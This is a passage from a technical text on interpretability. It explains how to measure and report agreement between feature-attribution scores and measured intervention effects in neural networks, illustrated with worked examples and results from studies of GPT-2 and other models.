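A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's activation as a combination of many features, most of which are zero on any given text. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested attributions for such features in layer 7 of GPT-2 small, using sentences from film reviews. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the features whether a review is positive, and applied IG and other methods to the probes' outputs. They then changed the features inside GPT-2 and measured the model's own logit for "wonderful" minus its logit for "awful".

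For a probe with one hidden layer, IG's rank correlation with the measured effects of 116 features was 0.278 for the size of the effects and −0.046 for their signed values. The correlations for SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, were 0.279 and −0.157. Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that agreement among attribution methods is not evidence that they identify causal features.

That conclusion is sound, but the low correlations don't show that IG mispredicts interventions on the function it explains. The paper's other probe is linear, so IG predicts exactly how the probe's output changes when a feature returns to its baseline, here the average value. Yet IG's correlations with the effects on GPT-2 were only 0.256 for size and −0.054 for signed values. The disagreement must therefore come from the differences between the two measurements.

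GPT-2 doesn't use the probe to compute its next word, so it may not use a feature that the probe uses, and vice versa. Xie and Al-Moubayed deliberately measured effects on GPT-2's own output because they wanted to know whether GPT-2 uses the features. Their result is therefore good evidence that explaining a probe is a poor way to find that out.

Another difference is that IG measured a change from the average, whereas the intervention in this comparison added a set amount to each feature. In a linear probe, adding an amount to a feature changes the output by that amount times the feature's weight. The weights alone are therefore closer than IG to the right prediction for this intervention, even though they contain no information about the feature's value in the text. Their signed correlation with the effects on GPT-2 was 0.410, compared with −0.054 for IG.

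Estimates can be far more accurate when the gradient and the measured effect are for the same output. Zhang and Wang applied attribution patching to about 2,500 sparse-autoencoder features in each of two other layers of GPT-2 small. They used IOI prompts and took the gradients from the language model itself. The estimates had a correlation of 0.9999 with the measured effects in layer 5 and 0.9996 in layer 9, even before the second-order correction.

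## How to measure and report agreement

The experiments described so far used many measures of agreement, and the same attribution scores can do well on one and badly on another. Suppose interventions on five components have effects of 10, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, and an attribution method gives them scores of 9, −1, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. The score for the largest effect is nearly right, but the other four scores have the wrong sign.

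The table compares these scores with the same scores doubled and with a trivial method that scores every component zero.

| Measure | Scores | Scores doubled | All scores zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.93 | 0.93 | undefined |
| Spearman correlation | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| Correct signs | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Overlap of the top 3, by absolute value | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | undefined |
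| AUROC for the top 3, by absolute value | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Relative absolute error | 54% | 131% | 100% |
| Infidelity, single removals | 2.2 | 17.3 | 20.5 |

Doubling the scores changes only the last two rows. The doubled scores have a larger absolute error than scores of zero. They do slightly better than scores of zero on infidelity, which squares each error and so gives the one large effect more weight.

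### Correlations

Let $\Delta_i$ be the measured effect of component $i$ and $a_i$ its score, with bars for averages. The Pearson correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2\,\sum_i (\Delta_i - \bar\Delta)^2}}$$

Pearson correlation equals 1 if the points lie on any rising straight line, so attribution scores that are ten times too large can still correlate perfectly with the measured effects. One large effect can also dominate the correlation. In the example, the first component contributes 57.6 of the 69.5 in the numerator, and without that component the correlation is −1.

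The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the ranks, so it ignores effect sizes and gives the order of small effects as much weight as the order of large ones.

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, found higher Pearson than Spearman correlations between predicted and measured effects in an image generator. They built graphs of how internal features influence one another, removed features one at a time and measured how the others changed. For graphs that explain features in the image-processing part of the network, the median Pearson correlation was 0.78 and the median Spearman correlation was 0.69. For the text part, they were 0.76 and 0.56. A few strong connections, which the graphs predicted well, dominated the Pearson correlation. Among weaker connections with similar predictions, the measured effects could differ by a factor of ten or more. Mazur and colleagues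 compared absolute values, so neither correlation shows whether the graphs predicted the direction of an effect correctly.

Predictions that rank effects almost perfectly can still get their sizes wrong. *Compact but Moving* (Chen and Liu, 2026) studied a recurrent network that predicts the motion of two objects. Chen and Liu used derivatives to predict how strongly 52 small changes to the network's internal state would alter its forecast, and the median Spearman correlation with the measured effects was at least 0.9994 in every condition. Those changes were a tenth as large as the study's main edit. When they predicted the effect of the full edit from derivatives at the unedited state, the median error ranged from 19% to 116% of the actual change. The two tests also started from different states, so the size of the change may not be the only reason for the difference.

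### Signs and the largest effects

Sign agreement is the share of components whose score and effect have the same sign. It counts a tiny effect as much as a large one, and a high value is easy to achieve if most effects have the same sign. If 95% of the effects are positive, a method that gives every component a positive score has 95% sign agreement.

Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026), in *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, reported Spearman and Pearson correlations and sign agreement together. They studied sparse-autoencoder features, some of which describe a whole turn of a conversation instead of a single token, and used gradients to estimate how strongly each feature influences features in later layers. They tested the 40 highest-scoring connections for each of 300 conversations and each of three kinds of autoencoder, for a total of 36,000 interventions.

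The signs agreed at least 95% of the time in every graph. The correlations distinguished better between the autoencoders. An autoencoder for single tokens had the highest Spearman correlation, and one trained on both tokens and turns had the highest Pearson correlation. Both correlations fell as the conversations got longer.

The near-perfect sign agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tested connections had the highest scores and were therefore unlikely to have effects near zero. The intervention also differed from what the scores estimate, because each score multiplies a slope by the source feature's activation, while the intervention added a vector of length one for every source feature, whatever its activation. For turn-level features in a linear model, the scores and measured effects would have the same signs, but their sizes would not be proportional. The correlations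 may therefore understate how well the scores predict the effect of removing a feature.

Top-$k$ overlap is the share of the $k$ largest effects that are also among the $k$ highest scores. It ignores the order within the top $k$ and everything below it. With $n$ components, random scores give an average overlap of $k/n$, which is 3% for the top 20 of 604 connections in the fly model.

AUROC is the probability that a component from the true top $k$ outscores one from outside it. It can be high even when the top of the ranking is mostly wrong. With 20 important connections among 604, an AUROC of 0.95 means that an important connection has, on average, 29 unimportant ones above it. AUROC also does not depend on the order within each group, so Dhawan could find AUROCs above 0.91 for scores whose Spearman correlation was near zero.

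### Errors in size

The relative absolute error compares the total error with the total size of the effects:

$$\frac{\sum_i |a_i - \Delta_i|}{\sum_i |\Delta_i|}$$

The error reflects wrong signs and wrong sizes but doesn't show which components are wrong. In the example, scores of 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1 would also have an error of 54%, although four of the five are exactly right. Counting the scores that fall within a stated tolerance, as in the tolerance-based definition of faithfulness, helps distinguish such cases. With a tolerance of 1, three of the original scores are within tolerance, compared with four of these.

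Infidelity, from *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019), extends the comparison to changes in several features at once. A random change $I$ is subtracted from the input, and infidelity is the expected squared difference between the predicted and the measured drop in output:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Bigl[\bigl(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i$ is a score per unit of change in feature $i$. IG scores already include the change from the baseline, so we must divide them by $x_i - x'_i$ before using this formula. For $f(x) = 2x$ at $x = 3$ with a baseline of zero, the IG score and the removal effect are both 6. Using 6 as $\phi_i$ would give a prediction of 6 × 3 = 18.

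The result depends on which changes are likely. The table gives the infidelity of three sets of scores for $x_1x_2$ at (1, 1), with zero as both baseline and replacement value.

| Scores | Removing one feature | Removing both | All three removals equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG: ½, ½ | 1/4 | 0 | 1/6 |
| Removal effects: 1, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 |
| ⅔, ⅔ | 1/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 |

The best scores in the last column differ from both the IG scores and the removal effects. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* explains that the scores with the lowest infidelity are a least-squares fit to the measured changes, so a different distribution of changes generally has a different best fit. An infidelity value therefore means little unless the report states the distribution.

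Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity and two other common measures, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency both test the set of features that an explanation marks as important. Comprehensiveness is the drop in output when we delete the set, so higher is better. Sufficiency is the drop when we keep only the set, so lower is better.

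Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank features differently, for example in a network that computes $\tfrac12\max(x_1, x_2) + 0.4\,x_3$ with all three features equal to 1. Deleting $x_1$ changes nothing, while deleting $x_3$ lowers the output by 0.4, so comprehensiveness ranks $x_3$ above $x_1$. Keeping only $x_1$ lowers the output by 0.4, while keeping only $x_3$ lowers it by 0.5, so sufficiency ranks $x_1$ above $x_3$.

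Shanklin and colleagues argue that every such measure combines three choices: which changed inputs to compare with the original, how to judge each comparison, and how to combine the judgements. They hold that these choices must be justified by how the explanation will be used. If the purpose is to predict the effects of stated interventions, those interventions determine which changed inputs to compare, and the natural way to judge each comparison is by the error in the predicted effect. The main remaining choice is how to combine the errors.

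### Zeros, ties and small denominators

Most components of a large network have almost no effect on a given output. Their order largely determines the rank correlations, and rounding errors can determine their signs. They also make the average error look small, because a score of zero is nearly right for all of them. One remedy is to report each measure twice, once for all components and once for a smaller group. That group should include the components with the largest effects, so that it covers any the method missed, and those with the highest scores, so that it covers false alarms.

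A report should state how it handles ties. In the example, the second and fifth components tie in absolute value for both effects and scores, so the overlap of the top two is either one or two, depending on how the software breaks the ties. In networks with ReLUs, many effects and scores can be exactly zero. For Spearman's correlation, tied components should get the average of their ranks, and the rule for sign agreement should cover zeros.

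Taking absolute values hides sign errors. In the example, it raises the Spearman correlation from 0 to 1, although four of the five scores have the wrong sign. This is harmless if readers use the scores only to choose which components to test, but not if they use them to predict whether an output will rise or fall.

Dividing a modest error by a small number can make it look very large. If we divide each error in the example by its own effect and average the results, the error is 162% instead of 54%. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a more extreme case in tests of circuits. These tests often take the change in the circuit's output between the corrupted and clean prompts and divide it by the full model's change. The ideal ratio is 1. On one prompt in GPT-2 small, the ratio's distance from 1 was 0.267 for a circuit of 31 edges but reached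 about 80 when Wu and colleagues added more edges.

Extreme values like this usually occurred when the full model's output hardly changed. For instance, if the model's output changes by 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.21, the ratio's distance from 1 is 20. If they change by 2 and 1.8, the distance is only 0.1, although the gap between circuit and model is 0.2 in both cases. Wu and colleagues found that this gap tended to be larger on prompts where the model's output changed more, the opposite of the pattern for the ratio. Reporting the gap alongside the ratio would prevent the misreading.

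### Pooling over inputs

Combining several inputs in one correlation can hide complete disagreement on each of them. Suppose the effects are 1, 2 and 3 on one prompt and 11, 12 and 13 on another, while the scores are 3, 2 and 1 on the first and 13, 12 and 11 on the second. The correlation is −1 on each prompt but 0.95 across all six pairs, because both effects and scores are larger on the second prompt. Computing the correlation separately for each input and reporting how the results vary is safer. Mazur and colleagues did this for each graph, and their Spearman correlations for image features ranged from 0.35 to 0.90.

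Scores and effects can also be correlated for one feature across many inputs, which does not test how well the scores rank the features of a single input. Koenen and Wright (2024), in *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution*, simulated data in which each feature had a separate effect on the outcome and trained networks on it. For each feature, they computed the Pearson correlation between the scores and the simulated effects over 1,000 test cases. IG with an average baseline did well, as did several related methods. But on a real dataset of criminal defendants, methods whose scores correlated strongly with one another for each feature often ranked the features of a single case differently. Koenen and Wright say such disagreement comes mainly from the baselines.

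In the earlier example $3x_1 + x_2$, changing the baseline from zero to the averages (1.9, 1) lowers every score of $x_1$ by 5.7 and every score of $x_2$ by 1. Over many inputs, each feature's old and new scores have a correlation of 1, yet at (2, 5) the two sets of scores rank the features in opposite orders. A correlation over inputs therefore can't detect a mismatched baseline in an additive model, but comparing the features within one input can.

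The choice of measure also changed which methods did best in the simulations. Plain gradients correlated poorly with the effects. But when the effects were linear and half of the 20 features were irrelevant, ranking features by the absolute values of their gradients separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones almost perfectly. IG did this less well, perhaps partly because even an important feature scores zero when it equals its baseline. Koenen and Wright compared the scores with the rule that generated the data, not with interventions on the networks. That rule had no interactions, so the high correlations are only weak evidence about networks whose features interact strongly.

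Pooling can also combine inputs that the network processes differently. Wu and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small and found that the sentence templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups, so an average over all templates may describe neither group's circuits well.

### Repeat runs and resampled prompts

Noise in the measured effects limits how well any score can agree with them. Repeating an intervention usually gives the same result apart from rounding, but not if the replacement value is a random draw or the model samples its output. Suppose each measured effect is a true effect plus independent noise. If the true effects have variance $T$ across components and the noise has variance $N$, two runs have an expected correlation of about

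$$R = \frac{T}{T + N}$$

If two runs have a correlation of $R$, a score that equals the true effects has a correlation of about $\sqrt{R}$ with a single run, which sets the ceiling for other scores. For example, if $R$ is 0.81, the ceiling is 0.9, and a score that reaches 0.85 is close to the best possible. Averaging $k$ runs raises the ceiling to $\sqrt{kR/(1 + (k-1)R)}$, which is 0.97 for four runs in this example. The scores and the effects should use separate random draws, because shared noise can push their correlation above the ceiling.

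The average agreement between runs is a useful baseline for overlap and other measures. In the fly model, the 20 most influential connections were the same in all three runs, so noise can't explain why the best method found only about 13 of them.

A component may really matter more on one prompt than on another, so differences between prompts are not noise of this kind. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured the exact effects of edges in GPT-2 small on individual prompts. The standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. When they estimated the effects with attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean, and they conclude that the approximation adds noise.

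Part of that increase may come from the estimates having lower means than the exact effects, since the mean is the ratio's denominator. If an edge's exact effects have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is 0.5. If every estimate is 1.2 too low, the standard deviation is still 1, but the mean falls to 0.8 and the ratio rises to 1.25. Comparing the estimates with the exact effects prompt by prompt would show whether the error is constant or varies.

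Méloux and colleagues then tested how stable EAP-IG's circuits are. They resampled the prompts with replacement 100 times, found a circuit for each new dataset and compared the circuits using the Jaccard index. This index is the number of edges that two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It averaged 0.561 over three models and three tasks. At that value, two circuits of equal size share about 72% of their edges.

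Circuits can be unstable even when the average effects are fairly precise. If the standard deviation of an edge's effect is half its mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts gives a standard error of 5% of the mean. But a circuit needs a cutoff, and small changes can move edges across it. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that a few borderline edges may explain some of the variation they saw.

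Settings also affect which edges a method selects. In one Llama model, EAP-IG selected 28 edges with one averaging method and type of replacement value, and 10 edges when the researchers changed both. The two circuits shared only three edges, although each gave a different answer from the full model on about a fifth of the inputs. Not all of the difference between the circuits is error, because changing the replacement values also changes the intervention whose effect EAP-IG estimates.

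Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. That is a reasonable check on sampling variation but not on accuracy, because a method that always selects the same wrong edges has an index of 1.

Better edge scores may make circuits more stable. EAP-IG weights every gradient on the path equally, even if most of the change in an edge's activation happens on a short part of the path. CEAP, a variant by Wu and colleagues, multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation during that step.

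Suppose an output is $y^2 + 0.8z$, with $y = x^2$ and $z = x$, and $x$ goes from 0 to 1. Patching $y$ back to zero lowers the output by 1, and patching $z$ lowers it by 0.8. EAP-IG ranks them in the wrong order, giving 2/3 to $y$ and 0.8 to $z$, while CEAP gives 1 and 0.8. Wu and colleagues prove that CEAP ranks separate branches like these correctly in general. In their experiments, CEAP's circuits were about as stable under resampling as EAP-IG's, or more so, and reproduced the model's behaviour about equally well.

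### Cases on a kink

An intervention effect is a difference between two outputs, so it remains exact even when the input lies on a kink, where the gradient is undefined. The gradient that software computes there depends on its convention. IG scores also depend on that convention if the integration path runs along a kink, even when they pass the completeness check.

One can argue for leaving such cases out of an agreement figure because the score is partly arbitrary, so a disagreement may reflect the software more than the attribution method. But users receive these scores too. Because ties often come from the structure of the data, leaving them out removes a particular kind of input. It also gives researchers an opportunity to discard cases that happen to disagree.

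The figure that excludes the affected cases describes the mathematical method where its gradients exist, while the figure for all cases describes what the software gives its users. A report can state both, for example: "The median Spearman correlation was 0.74 for the 960 unaffected inputs and 0.70 for all 1,000, with the derivative of a ReLU at zero set to 0." The researchers should choose the rule for identifying affected cases before they see the effects. For a plain gradient, they could count an input as affected if a ReLU receives zero or a maximum has a tie. For IG, they could count a path as affected if this happens at several consecutive points. The rule also needs a stated tolerance because rounding can turn a zero into a tiny number.

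Inputs near a kink but not on it should stay in the main figure, because the gradient exists there. If it mispredicts the effect of a replacement that crosses the kink, that counts as an error of the method.

One-sided derivatives can show what is happening at a kink:

$$\partial_i^- f(x) = \lim_{h \to 0^+} \frac{f(x) - f(x_{i \leftarrow x_i - h})}{h} \qquad\qquad \partial_i^+ f(x) = \lim_{h \to 0^+} \frac{f(x_{i \leftarrow x_i + h}) - f(x)}{h}$$

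The table gives them at (1, 1) for three networks from an earlier section. The first two compute $\min(x_1, x_2)$ and the third computes $x_1 - x_2$.

| Network | Software's gradient | Left derivatives | Right derivatives | Removal effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
| $x_1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 1) |
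| $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$ | (0, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |

The one-sided derivatives, unlike the software's gradient, depend only on the function. For the minimum, the left and right derivatives differ, so the function itself has a kink. For the third network they are equal, and the software's gradient of zero is an error. Removing a feature lowers it from 1 to 0, so the left derivative is the relevant one. Multiplied by the change of 1, it matches the removal effects in all three networks, though in general a removal may cross further kinks.

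Researchers can approximate both derivatives by running the network with the feature slightly lowered and again with it slightly raised. This takes two forward passes per feature, so it is practical mainly for the affected cases. For IG, they can instead shift the baseline slightly in several directions and report the range of scores.

### What to report

When two attribution methods disagree, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends checking that they explain the same output and divide the input into the same features. The next steps are to compare their baselines and to measure each method's numerical error against a more accurate run. Only if all of these match should a report call the disagreement substantive. The same order of checks suits a comparison between scores and interventions, and a reader can follow it if the report includes:

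- The function and the output. This means the exact model and whether the output is a logit, a probability or a loss, for the scores and for the interventions.
- The baseline and the replacement value. If they differ, the report should also give the measured effect of switching from one to the other.
- The path, including which features or components move together and what happens to the rest.
- The number of points, where they lie on the path, and the completeness residual. Because errors can cancel in the residual, the report should also say how much the individual scores change when the number of points doubles.
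- The affected cases, if any gradients were undefined, with the convention used and the results with and without them.
- Several measures, covering at least ranking, sign and size, with their spread over inputs and confidence intervals. To compute the intervals, researchers should resample whole inputs, because the many effects measured on one input are not independent. If the effects are noisy, the ceiling from repeat runs belongs here too.
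- The result of a trivial comparison score on the same measures. Useful choices are zero for every component, the size of each replacement, and each component's average effect on other inputs. If IG does no better than the size of the replacement, its gradients have added nothing useful.
- The worst cases, such as the input with the lowest agreement, the largest effect that the scores missed and the highest score for a component with no effect. If researchers can't intervene on every component, they should also test a random sample of the low-scoring ones.
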